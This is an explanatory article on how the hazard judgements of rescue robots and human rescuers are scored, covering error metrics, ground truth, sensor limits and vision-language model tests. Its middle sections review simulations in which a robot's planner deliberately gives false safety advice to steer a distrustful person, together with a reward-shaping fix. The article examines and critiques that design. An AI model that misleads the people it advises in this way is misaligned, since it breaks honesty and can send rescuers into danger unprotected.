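# Robot and human accuracy in hazard assessment during search and rescue

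## What a hazard estimate is and how its accuracy is measured

Search and rescue robots are ground vehicles, drones and underwater craft that rescue teams send into places too dangerous or cramped for people, such as collapsed buildings and fires. For *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues interviewed firefighters, disaster responders and researchers who deploy with them. Most described robots as tools for gathering information or doing physical work beyond human ability, and did not expect them to replace rescuers. Hazard assessment is the part of information-gathering that concerns danger, such as whether a floor will hold or whether there is gas in a stairwell. The robot supplies an estimate, and a person usually decides how to respond.

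*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) simulates that decision. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the true situation is hidden.) A person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot enters each building first, with a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect armed gunmen, and a microphone. It then declares the building safe or unsafe, and the person chooses whether to put on protective gear before entering. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If the person enters a dangerous building without it, they die and the team must search the whole town again from the start. The mission is reconnaissance, but *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*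 (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) adapts the same choice to search and rescue.

A hazard is anything in the environment that can harm a person or a robot. Official definitions are about as broad. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR), in its entry *Hazard*, includes any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. The UN definition excludes armed conflict, so it might not cover gunmen, though they are obviously a hazard to a rescuer.

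The danger level of a place is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a harmful threat is present there. Guo and colleagues distinguish it from the threat itself, which in their model is either present or absent at each site. An estimate of 0.3 is therefore not wrong just because the room turned out to contain no threat.

The standard definition of risk, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (*risk*, 2013), combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability of harm itself has two parts, which *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (2025) separates. Each cell of its map has a probability that a hazard is present, and each hazardous cell has a lethality, the probability that a robot fails on entering it. As an invented example, suppose two cells each have a 0.3 chance of holding a hazard, with lethality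 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A robot's chance of failing on entry is then 0.27 in the first cell and 0.03 in the second.

The consequence also sets the decision threshold, the danger level above which a precaution is worth taking. In the game that Wang and colleagues built, the gear adds about a minute. If starting over adds 20 minutes (an invented figure) and the gear always works, wearing it saves time on average whenever the danger level exceeds 1/20, or 0.05. A robot and a person who agree about the danger can still disagree about wearing the gear if they weigh time and injury differently. An accuracy test cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

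Some hazard scores between 0 and 1 are not probabilities. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formal definition of a hazard as a scenario with its probability, and of a risk as the same pair plus a consequence. But its hazard indicator for factory robots leaves out the probability and uses a weighted average of scores for the worker's distance from the robot, the robot's velocity and the direction of the worker's head. A value of 0.55 therefore does not mean that harm follows 55 times in 100. The indicator may still rank situations usefully, but nobody can check it against how often harm occurs until someone has related its values to probabilities.

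### From a sensor reading to a warning

*SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a humanoid robot for industrial sites that assesses fires in the usual sequence of steps. When an image-recognition model detects fire or smoke in camera frames, the software locates the source from depth data and uses a map of the facility to identify the affected equipment. It then grades the severity by the share of the frame the fire fills, the density of the smoke, and the colour and rate of spread of the flames. The robot can alert a control centre and warn people nearby through its speakers.

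Robots that explore also need a map. *VULCAN* (2026), a system for indoor fires, divides the building into a grid and gives each cell a hazard intensity, a weighted combination of temperature, smoke density and sensing uncertainty. A cell can score high because it is hot or because the sensors had a poor view of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Designers also disagree about what value the map should give places the robot has not examined. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* starts every cell at 0.5. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), a simulated rescue, starts every cell at zero, the value for safe ground with no fire, and uses a separate confidence value to show that the robot has not looked there. The confidence fades while a cell is out of view, since the stored reading may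 be out of date. *SAFARI* (2026) uses three categories: evidence of a hazard, sufficient negative evidence, and inconclusive. A frame with no detection counts as negative evidence for a place only if the place was in view and the camera should have been able to detect a hazard of the size in question there. *SAFARI*'s rule seems the safest of the three for rescuers, who might otherwise mistake an unsearched room for a clear one.

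A robot's warning often contains less information than its software has computed. In the game by Wang and colleagues, the robot's software might estimate a 33% chance that a shop contains toxic chemicals. It weighs possible injury against lost time, and the robot then announces only "safe" or "unsafe". A person who hears "safe" cannot tell whether the danger level is 0.01 or 0.04. The researchers therefore wrote templates that let the robot add how confident it is, or that its image processing fails to detect gunmen 30% of the time.

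A firefighter's estimate begins with cues. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports interviews with 30 experienced firefighters, half in the UK and half in Nigeria, and lists 41 cues, including cracked walls, the colour and texture of smoke, smells, heat and vibration in the ground. One crew commander described opening a door and seeing smoke come out and then suddenly get sucked back in. This means the fire is short of oxygen, so the crew pulls the door shut.

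Experts use experience to turn the cue into a judgement, often without deliberating. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 156 decision points. At more than 80% of those points, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew a typical response. There was evidence of comparing options side by side at fewer than 12%. The expert's estimate may therefore never become a number, which makes it hard to score. Interviews like these can establish which cues experts use, but not how often the experts are right.

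Much of this expertise becomes less useful when the expert becomes an operator, the person who supervises or drives a robot from a distance. A video feed carries no smell or heat, and its narrow view makes it easy to lose track of the surroundings or overlook a hazard just outside the frame. However, the robot may carry sensors that go beyond human perception, and Delmerico and colleagues mention accurate 3D range sensing and chemical sensors. Robbert Heinecke, a Rotterdam fire brigade team leader, told them that a robot able to locate heat, gas and smoke would give operators a real-time picture of the hazards inside a burning building.

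### Counting errors and scoring probabilities

A miss is a hazard that the robot or person does not report. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that does not exist. Recall is the share of actual hazards that are reported, and precision is the share of reports that are correct. If a building holds 10 hazards and a robot reports 8 of them, plus 4 that do not exist, its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/12, or about 67%.

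It is easy to improve either recall or precision by letting the other get worse. A robot that raises an alarm everywhere has perfect recall, and one that rarely raises an alarm can have excellent precision. In *Early Recall, Late Precision*, Lei, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain that rescue work needs both, because low recall means missing real targets and low precision wastes operating time on false ones. They thought software could largely solve recall on its own, but that precision was hard to achieve without a human operator supervising. Their system looked for specified objects in an underground competition, so their conclusion may not apply to hazards in general.

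Precision also depends on how common the hazard is. In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of rooms that contain gas and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean rooms. If 20 of 2,000 rooms contain gas, it detects 19 of them and raises false alarms in 99 of the 1,980 clean rooms. Only 19 of its 118 alarms are correct, a precision of about 16%. If half of the 2,000 rooms contain gas, the same detector gives 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 95%. High precision on a test set full of hazards is therefore a poor guide to precision at a site where hazards are rare.

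Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be misleading. In the same 2,000 rooms, a broken detector that never raises an alarm would be right 99% of the time while missing every hazard.

Recall and precision apply to yes-or-no reports. For probability estimates, the natural measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often hazards occur. If a robot is well calibrated, about three in ten of the sites it rates at 0.3 hold a hazard. Checking this takes many sites. Good calibration is also not enough on its own. If 20 of the 2,000 rooms hold a hazard, a robot that rates every room at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which rooms to avoid.

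The Brier score rewards estimates that are calibrated and that also separate dangerous sites from safe ones. For each site, take the estimate p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the hazard was present and 0 if it was not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all sites. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here it is for three sites, again with invented numbers:

| Site | Outcome | Robot's estimate | Robot's squared error | Person's estimate | Person's squared error |
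|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.047 | | 0.11 |

The robot scored better overall, although the person did better at site B. Answering 0.5 everywhere would score 0.25. If the robot had given site A an estimate of 0.1, that one confident mistake would have raised its squared error there to 0.81 and its Brier score to about 0.30, which is worse than answering 0.5 everywhere.

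The Brier score squares each error, so it penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally. An estimate of 0.1 for a room full of gas receives a penalty of 0.81, and so does an estimate of 0.9 for a room without gas. In the protective-gear game, the underestimate can kill the rescuer, while the overestimate wastes a minute. A robot could have the better Brier score and still be the worse adviser if its errors occur where they do the most harm.

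### Where the right answer comes from

All these measures need ground truth, the answer that the estimate is scored against. It can come from a planted object, an instrument reading, later events or an expert's label.

Planted objects allow the most reliable measurement of accuracy, because the experimenters know where they put them. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 search missions for items such as climbing rope, drills and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A programmer who places a hazard in a simulation also knows its location. These tests are less realistic, because a drill on the floor doesn't threaten anyone the way an unstable building does. The experimenters also choose how many objects to plant, which affects precision.

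A gas meter or thermometer measures the actual hazard, but only at its own location and with some error. If the robot carries the same type of sensor, both may make the same errors, which makes the robot seem more accurate than it is.

Checking a hazard estimate against later events, such as whether a wall fell, can mislead. In *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments*, the software has no direct measurement of hazards and infers them from whether robots survive. A robot that crosses a hazardous cell with a lethality of 0.2 has an 80% chance of surviving, so its survival does not show that the cell is safe. Similarly, if a crew props up a wall after a warning and the wall stands, the outcome does not show whether the warning was right.

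Expert labels are common where no instrument can measure the hazard, as with human labels of how safe terrain is to cross. A test based on these labels cannot show that a robot is better than the people who made them, because it counts every disagreement with a label as the robot's error. If experts label 100 scenes and get 10 wrong, a robot that judges every scene correctly scores 90%, while one that reproduces all the experts' labels, including the mistakes, scores 100%. Using a panel of experts helps only to a limited extent. A robot may match the panel's majority more often than any single member does, but this shows only that it predicts the panel well. Someone has to check the disputed scenes by other means to show that the robot judges the hazard better.

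### What makes a comparison fair

No published study appears to have tested a robot and working rescuers on the same real hazards and scored both against an independent answer. Most comparisons between them are therefore inferred from separate tests, which can differ in the scene, the information available, the time allowed or the question asked.

Accuracy depends partly on the scene, because some hazards are harder to assess than others. Both sets of firefighter interviews deliberately covered non-routine incidents that had challenged the officers' expertise. A robot's score on clear photographs of flames doesn't show whether it would assess such incidents better or worse than the officers did.

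Comparisons between robots and people most easily go wrong when the two have different information. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the person's estimate dates from before the mission, while the robot gets to scan the site, so a gap between their estimates does not necessarily mean that the robot reasons better from the same evidence. An experiment that gives both the same images tests judgement, while one that lets each use everything available in the field, such as the robot's gas sensor or the firefighter's nose and ears, tests something closer to practice. Both experiments are reasonable, but a result from one does not carry over to the other.

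Fires spread, so an estimate from ten minutes ago and one from now may differ without either being wrong. The time available to think also affects accuracy. Fire commanders often decide in seconds. A test that gives a person one glance at a picture while the robot combines readings from a whole patrol mostly measures the robot's advantage in time and information.

The robot and the person must also be asked the same question. "Is there fire in this image?", "How severe is it?" and "Should the crew go in?" can have different right answers, and ground that is safe for a tracked robot may not be safe for a firefighter. Even with identical wording, a robot set to raise an alarm at a danger level of 0.05 will miss fewer hazards and raise more false alarms than a person who speaks up only at 0.5, even if both judge the danger the same. Asking both for a probability avoids this problem. If only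 yes-or-no answers are available, the tester can adjust the robot's threshold until its false-alarm rate equals the person's and then compare the misses.

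## A mathematical model in which the robot is the better judge

Nobody has directly measured whether robots or rescuers judge hazards better, but researchers can assume an answer and calculate the consequences. Guo and colleagues do this in a simulated rescue mission adapted from Wang and colleagues' protective-gear game. At each site, the robot recommends either wearing the gear or going in without it. The original game had human players, but Guo and colleagues use equations to model both the person and the robot.

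### How the model represents accuracy

For each site, the simulation draws a danger level d between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then places a threat there with probability d. About half the sites therefore contain a threat. The robot and the person each have only an estimate of d.

Both estimates come from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters κd and κ(1 − d). Its mean is d and its variance is d(1 − d)/(κ + 1). A larger κ (kappa) makes the estimates more accurate, because they cluster more tightly around the true danger level. At a site with d = 0.25, the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.09 if κ is 20.

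Guo and colleagues assume that the robot has a larger κ than the person. This is plausible when the robot has just scanned the site and the person is relying on older information, but it is not based on measurements of real robots or rescuers. The simulation therefore provides no evidence that robots are the better judges.

The Brier score shows how big an advantage a given κ represents. Its average over all sites is 1/6 + 1/(6(κ + 1)). The 1/6 is unavoidable, since even someone who knew that d was exactly 0.5 could not tell whether the threat was there. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated an earlier version of the mission. In one part of it, κ was 3 for the person and 50 for the robot, which gives Brier scores of 0.208 and 0.170. The robot's score is close to the best possible, 0.167, which requires perfect knowledge of d. The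 person's score is halfway between that and 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 everywhere.

### When the gear is worth wearing

Each outcome has a health cost and a time cost, in arbitrary units. Meeting a threat costs 100 units of health without gear and 1 unit with it. Searching a site with no threat takes 250 units of time with gear and 30 without, and a threat raises these to 300 and 50. (The 2023 text names the two costs in the wrong order at one point, but the 2021 paper has the same table with the right labels.) Health has a weight of 1 and time a weight of 0.2, which gives these total costs:

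| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 1 + 0.2 × 300 = 61 | 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110 |
| No threat | 0 + 0.2 × 250 = 50 | 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6 |

At danger level d, the average loss from wearing the gear is 61d + 50(1 − d), or 50 + 11d. The average loss from going without it is 110d + 6(1 − d), or 6 + 104d. The two are equal when 93d = 44, so the decision threshold is about 0.47.

That threshold seems very high for a rescue, because it means someone facing a 40% chance of a threat should go in unprotected. The threshold depends on the weights, which the researchers chose. Halving the weight of time to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 0.23, and a weight of 0.02 lowers it to about 0.04.

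Accuracy matters because a poor estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If d is 0.25, the person should not wear the gear, but taking the estimate at face value leads to the wrong choice about 15% of the time if κ is 4 and about 2% if κ is 20. If d is 0.75, the person should wear the gear, and the estimate leads to the wrong choice about 11% of the time if κ is 4 and 0.5% if κ is 20. The wrong choice is worse than the right one by an average of 21 units at the safer site and 26 at the more dangerous one. Mistakes are most common near the threshold, where they do the least harm, so extra accuracy helps less than one might expect.

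### Trust, and a person who does the opposite

The model stores trust as two running totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. The level of trust is α/(α + β). If the recommendation matches what is in the site (gear is recommended and there is a threat, or no gear is recommended and there is no threat), α goes up by a fixed amount. Otherwise β goes up. In the 2021 simulation, a match adds 10 to α and a mismatch adds 20 to β. A person who starts with α = 100 and β = 50 has a trust level of 0.67, which rises to 0.69 after one match or falls to 0.59 after one mismatch.

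Guo and Yang (2020) provide some evidence for this part of the model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They tested it on data from 39 people who had completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. The participants used threat alerts from drones that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and reported their trust after each trial. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 trust scale, and for most participants a failure counted for more than a success.

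However, the simulated person judges advice by its outcome, and good advice can have a bad outcome. Even if a robot knew every danger level exactly and always gave the correct recommendation, about a quarter of its recommendations would fail to match what was found at the site, because unlikely threats sometimes turn up and likely ones sometimes don't. Because failures count double, trust in this robot would settle at only about 0.6. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, saw a related problem in their simulation. When the robot and the person were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though they agreed about what mattered. The robot seemed overcautious because it recommended protection that often turned out to be unnecessary.

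The 2023 simulation uses a separate assumption about how trust affects the person's choice. The person follows the recommendation with probability equal to their trust, and otherwise does the opposite. If their trust is 0.3 and the robot recommends wearing gear, they put it on 30% of the time and go in without it 70% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this the reverse-psychology model.

### Why the robot gives false advice

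The robot's planning software chooses recommendations that minimize the expected loss over the whole mission, giving later sites less weight. At the first site in the 2023 simulation, the robot estimates the danger at 0.06. The expected loss is about 12 units if the person goes in without gear and about 51 if they wear it, so the honest recommendation is not to wear it. But if trust is 0.3, the person will probably do the opposite of whatever the robot recommends. Honest advice then has an expected loss of about 39 units, and false advice about 24. Considering this site alone, false advice has a lower expected loss whenever trust is below 0.5.

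Planning for later sites makes this worse, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what the robot advises is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys. False advice usually turns out to be wrong, which lowers trust further. In the 2021 simulation, the robot sometimes gave false advice even when trust was slightly above 0.5, because failures change trust faster than successes and lowering trust was therefore the quicker way to make the person predictable.

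Whether this helps or harms depends on the person. Guo and colleagues also simulated a person who, when not following the robot, wears the gear with probability equal to their own estimate of the danger. They call this the disuse model. A robot planning for such a person gave no false advice. Guo and colleagues then tested what happens when the robot is wrong about which kind of person it is working with. The table shows the average cost of a 15-site mission over 10,000 runs, starting from a trust level of 0.33, with κ = 2 for the person and κ = 50 for the robot.

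| What the robot's software assumes | Cost if the person does the opposite | Cost if the person uses their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The person does the opposite | 768 | 809 |
| The person uses their own judgement | 878 | 711 |

Planning for reverse psychology gains 110 units on average if the assumption is true and loses 98 if it is false. These averages include time, so the risk to the rescuer is clearer at a single dangerous site. Suppose the danger level is 0.9, trust is 0.3, and the robot falsely advises against wearing protective gear. If the person tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises, the false advice reduces the chance that they go in unprotected from 70% to 30%. If they use their own judgement instead, and would wear the gear 90% of the time without the robot, the false advice raises the chance that they go in unprotected from 7% to 37%.

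### Rewarding the robot for earning trust

The 2021 remedy gave the robot's software a bonus for recommendations that raised trust. The bonus was about 30 units at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the fifteenth. It removed most of the false advice at early sites but not at the last one, where no later sites remained for trust to affect. Designers also could not predict how much performance the bonus would sacrifice.

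Guo and colleagues address that second problem in 2023 with potential-based reward shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning, in which software learns or plans by maximizing a numerical reward. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state of trust. Whenever trust moves from state s to state s′, the robot earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount per site, here 0.9. Over the whole mission, almost everything cancels, because each intermediate state adds its potential once and subtracts it once. After N sites, the discounted total is

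γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The robot cannot change the starting state, so the bonus affects its choices only through the final state. The robot will accept a worse result on the task only if a higher final potential makes up for the loss. The lost performance therefore cannot exceed γᴺ times the difference in expected final potential between the policies with and without the bonus. The designer can keep the loss within ε by ensuring that the highest and lowest potentials reachable by the end of the mission differ by at most ε/γᴺ.

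Guo and colleagues use a potential proportional to α, the total of good experiences. The bonuses then add up to ε/N for each recommendation that matches the site, plus a constant that the robot cannot affect. A robot that is right at every site therefore receives only ε more than one that is always wrong, which explains the guarantee that sacrificing more than ε is never worthwhile.

They then looked again at the first site, with its estimated danger of 0.06. With ε = 0, the robot gets no bonus for a correct recommendation, and its advice changes from false to honest as trust rises past 0.5. With ε = 30, it is also honest at some lower levels of trust, and with ε = 300 it gives honest advice in most cases. If the mission has 15 sites, as in the 2021 simulation, the bonus is 2 units with ε = 30 and 20 with ε = 300. Considering the first site alone, the robot would then gain from false advice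 only at trust levels below about 0.48 with the smaller bonus and about 0.27 with the larger one.

A guarantee of losing no more than 300 units (ε = 300) rules out almost nothing. The best and worst gear decisions differ by an average of about 23 units per site. With a discount of 0.9, that adds up to at most about 233 units over a typical mission of any length. The guarantee is meaningful at ε = 30, since one wrong decision at the first site loses about 38 units, but much of the false advice seems to remain. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method increases trust with minimal loss in task performance. The actual loss may well have been small, but the guarantee alone does not show that.

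They mention that the same method could steer trust towards a chosen level instead of always increasing it. This seems like a better goal for rescue work, where too much trust in a robot is also dangerous. Researchers are still working on the conflict between influence and trust. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), for example, deals with robots that influence people by behaving unpredictably, and treats the resulting loss of trust as the main trade-off in the design.

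### How much depends on the assumptions

Both estimates in the model are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average at every danger level. An error at one site is unrelated to errors at other sites, and the robot's errors are unrelated to the person's. These assumptions favor any formula that pools the two estimates, and they are probably optimistic, because real errors are often systematic. If smoke obscures a robot camera's view in one room, it will probably do so in the next, and every estimate in the building may be too low.

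Unbiased estimates can also be badly calibrated. If κ is 3, sites that the person rates at 0.9 contain a threat only about 72% of the time, because many of those estimates are high partly by chance. If κ is 50, they contain one about 88% of the time. Anyone who reads the less accurate estimates as probabilities will overstate the danger when the estimates are high and understate it when they are low.

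The model also assumes, less realistically, that the person's own estimate has no effect on their choice. If the robot recommends gear, someone whose trust in it is 0.3 will usually go in unprotected, even if they are almost certain that the building contains a gunman. This person would often be better off without a robot. Trust in a perfect robot settles at 0.6, and at that level its honest and correct advice leads to an average loss of about 54 units per site. A person with no robot who wore the gear with probability equal to their own estimate would lose an average of 49, however noisy that estimate was, as long as it was unbiased. A person who always followed the perfect robot would lose an average of 45.

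The 2021 simulations also show that a more accurate robot helps only if its accuracy affects what people do. In one case, the person's κ was 2, initial trust was 0.67, and the person used their own judgement when they distrusted the robot's advice, as the robot's software assumed. Raising the robot's κ from 2 to 50 then cut the cost of the mission from 723 to 700 units, or about 3%. When the person instead did the opposite of distrusted advice, initial trust was 0.33 and the robot stayed honest, the same increase did not reduce the cost (876 units before and 878 after).

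The two simulations had no human participants. They show how a robot should behave if people respond to advice in a certain way, but only experiments can show whether people respond that way.

### Whether people do the opposite of advice they distrust

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) tested a robot built on the reverse-psychology assumption. Forty-five people searched 100 simulated houses with a drone that recommended whether to use an armored vehicle for protection. The trust update predicted reported trust with a typical error of 0.127. Some participants, whom the researchers call disbelievers, generally reported low trust. The analysis covers their trust and personality but not their choices, so it doesn't show how often they did the opposite of what the drone recommended. The researchers called for tests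 of other behavior models.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) switched to a version of the disuse model. In two experiments, 54 students searched 40 sites per mission, again with the option of using an armored vehicle. The students reported their trust after each site, and the researchers counted how often they chose the recommended action. If people followed advice with probability equal to their trust and otherwise did the opposite, the number of agreements should be about 40 times their average trust. The table compares that prediction with the results for the 24 students in the second experiment, who worked with three versions of the robot's software.

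| How the software weighed health against time | Average trust | Agreements predicted by reverse psychology | Agreements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed the student shared its own weights | 0.42 | 16.8 | 28.2 |
| Learned the student's weights but used its own | 0.45 | 18.0 | 28.7 |
| Learned and adopted the student's weights | 0.65 | 26.0 | 35.6 |

The students agreed with the robot far more often than reverse psychology predicts. The first experiment shows the same pattern. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73, which predicts about 29 agreements, but about 35 to 36 were observed. This is strong evidence against the exact rule in the 2023 simulation. It is weaker evidence that no student ever deliberately did the opposite of what the robot advised, because the figures are averages and a student who set the trust slider to 42 may not have meant that they would follow the advice 42%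 of the time.

In the model that Bhat and colleagues used for these two experiments, the person follows the robot with probability t, their level of trust. Otherwise they choose for themselves and are more likely to pick the action with the better expected result for them. The probability of agreement is t + (1 − t)q, where q is the chance that their own choice matches the recommendation. With t = 0.42 and q = 0.5, this gives 28.4 agreements out of 40, close to the 28.2 observed. Nobody measured q separately, so other values of t and q could fit as well.

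In their 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues suggest that the same 24 students could usually make up their own minds from the drone's estimate of the threat level, which the screen showed along with the recommendation. The students seem to have followed much the same policy whichever version of the robot they had. This would explain why they agreed more with the version that had learned their preferences, since it recommended what they would have done anyway. The result may not carry over to a rescuer who hears only "safe" or "unsafe" and so has less information.

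People do sometimes react against advice. The four consumer studies in *Reactance to Recommendations* found that unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's first impression can provoke resistance and contrary choices. Doing the opposite can also be rational if the person believes that the robot is usually wrong. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a reconnaissance mission in which a robot correctly recommends light armor, but a person who thinks it is faulty may infer that there are gunmen and choose heavy armor. This seems a plausible reaction to "safe". A person seems less likely to take armor off because a robot they distrust says "dangerous", but the reverse-psychology model treats the two cases the same way.

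In the experiments in *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervised a robot and could intervene in its work. Most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks. This is closer to the disuse model, although stopping a robot's action is different from rejecting its advice.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products and then showed them a portfolio recommended by AI. Of these employees, 81% changed their allocation, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half of the suggested amount. Few people moved away from the recommendation, but the experiment did not look separately at those who distrusted the AI, and nobody was in danger. A better test for rescue work would give everyone the same sensor readings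 but only some people the robot's recommendation. People who distrust the robot are reacting against its advice if they choose the recommended action less often than people who never saw the recommendation, and ignoring the advice if they choose that action equally often.

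## Tests of how well robots recognise hazards

Guo and colleagues assume in their model that the robot estimates danger more accurately than the person. This is most plausible for hazards that people cannot perceive unaided, such as carbon monoxide or radiation from a lost medical source. But rescuers carry detectors too, so a robot's main advantage with these hazards is that it can take readings without exposing anyone.

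### Hazards that need an instrument

A patent by Nielsen, Bruemmer and colleagues, *Robots, systems, and methods for hazard evaluation and visualization* (2013), covers a robot that maps a hazard by measuring its intensity at each of the many places the robot visits. Such a map can be wrong even if the instrument works perfectly. The examples below use invented numbers.

One reason is that gas sensors take time to respond. In a simple model, a sensor's reading after t seconds in a steady cloud is a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the true concentration, where τ is the sensor's time constant. Suppose τ is 20 seconds and a robot drives at 0.5 m/s through a cloud 5 m wide. It spends 10 seconds in the gas, and the reading peaks at 39% of the true concentration as the robot leaves. An alarm set at half the true concentration would never sound. An alarm set at a fifth of it would start about 2 m into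 the cloud and continue through nearly 7 m of clean air on the other side.

Radiation detectors also need time, because the particles or photons they count arrive at random, which makes short readings noisy. If the background averages 10 counts per second, a one-second reading typically varies by about 3 counts, and a source that adds 5 is hard to notice. In a ten-second reading, the background is about 100 counts, the typical variation is 10, and the source adds 50.

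A robot's readings also depend on where its sensors are. Methane rises and propane sinks, so a detector on a low robot may miss methane that has collected under the ceiling. Radiation from a small, unshielded source falls with the square of the distance, and rubble between the source and the robot reduces it further. A reading taken at a distance can therefore greatly understate the dose to a rescuer kneeling next to the source.

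Finally, a robot cannot measure everywhere. Suppose it takes readings at the corners of 4 m squares, and a small source lies in the middle of one square. The robot takes its nearest readings 2.8 m from the source, where the dose rate is only an eighth of what it is at 1 m. Software that fills the gap by averaging the four corners would give the middle the same low value, although it is the most dangerous spot on the map. Better software can correct for a known delay, but it cannot reliably locate a source that the robot never went near.

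### Smoke, heat and hot surfaces

Smoke blocks and scatters visible light, so ordinary cameras are least useful in the most dangerous parts of a fire. In a review of technology for detecting and fighting wildfires, Baydemir (2026) concludes that thermal infrared imaging generally penetrates smoke better.

Thermal cameras have their own sources of error, though. In thermal crossover, an object and its background reach the same temperature and the contrast between them disappears, so a person may become hard to pick out against a wall that the fire has warmed to skin temperature. A hot surface, such as an engine or a metal roof in the sun, can also look like a fire. The camera records only the temperature of the surface facing it, so a door can look normal if the fire behind it has not yet heated the near side.

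Combining sensors helps, but designers still have to balance false alarms against missed fires. A robot that reports a fire only when both its thermal and ordinary cameras detect one will ignore many hot roofs, but it will also miss a fire that smoke hides from the ordinary camera. Baydemir adds that laboratory tests and controlled burns are only partly realistic, so good results in them may not carry over to a real fire.

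Yara (2026), in *HorusEye*, tested how smoke affects vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Yara added artificial smoke to 3,811 photographs and asked models to draw a box around a particular person. The score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.64 on clear images to 0.57 in smoke, and Qwen2-VL-2B from 0.59 to 0.55. These losses are modest, but the smoke was simulated and of medium density, and locating a person is a different task from assessing a hazard. Yara also reports much larger losses on "thermal" images, but these are ordinary photographs converted to grey, so these results are not evidence about thermal cameras.

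### A workshop after an earthquake

Many hazards, such as an unsecured gas cylinder or a blocked emergency shower, have no dedicated instrument to detect them, but vision-language models might recognise them. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings*, Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in a virtual-reality model of a shared workshop after an earthquake.

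A simulated ground robot drove around the room and took photos at a fixed rate. The software sent each photo to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt to act as an expert safety inspector and explain why each item might be hazardous. Wherever the model reported a hazard, the software placed a red pin in the virtual room. When a person wearing a headset came within 1 m of a pin, a panel opened with the warning, which they could also listen to.

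The researchers surveyed the room against US workplace safety rules and listed 19 hazards as the ground truth. GPT-4o found 18 of them and raised four false alarms, giving it a recall of 94.7% (18/19) and a precision of 81.8% (18/22). Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model with downloadable weights, received the same images and prompt. Its recall was 31.6% and its precision was 50%, which corresponds to six hazards found and six false alarms.

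Eskandari and colleagues predicted that a vision-language model would find at least 80% of the hazards, and they conclude that the result supports this. The support is weak because, even if the 19 hazards were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's recall would run from about 74% to nearly 100%. The researchers had also chosen GPT-4o partly for its performance in pilot studies, which may have biased the comparison with Qwen. Since the rules cover ordinary workplaces, the result does not show whether GPT-4o could judge a cracked wall or a sagging ceiling.

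Every room in the test contained hazards. The paper's false-positive figure of 21.1% is the four false alarms divided by the 19 hazards, not the share of safe objects or scenes that the model reported as dangerous. In about 40 images, the model raised two false alarms about objects that did not exist. If GPT-4o invented objects at the same rate in a building with no hazards, 400 images would produce about 20 false warnings.

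The study also recruited 27 participants at a university, but it did not score them on finding hazards. They all explored the workshop first without the pins and then with them, so they already knew the room when they saw the pins. They rated the system on five-point scales, with averages of 4.60 for clarity and 4.16 for trust, and only one person preferred the room without pins. These responses do not show whether GPT-4o found more hazards than the participants would have, or whether the pins helped them find more.

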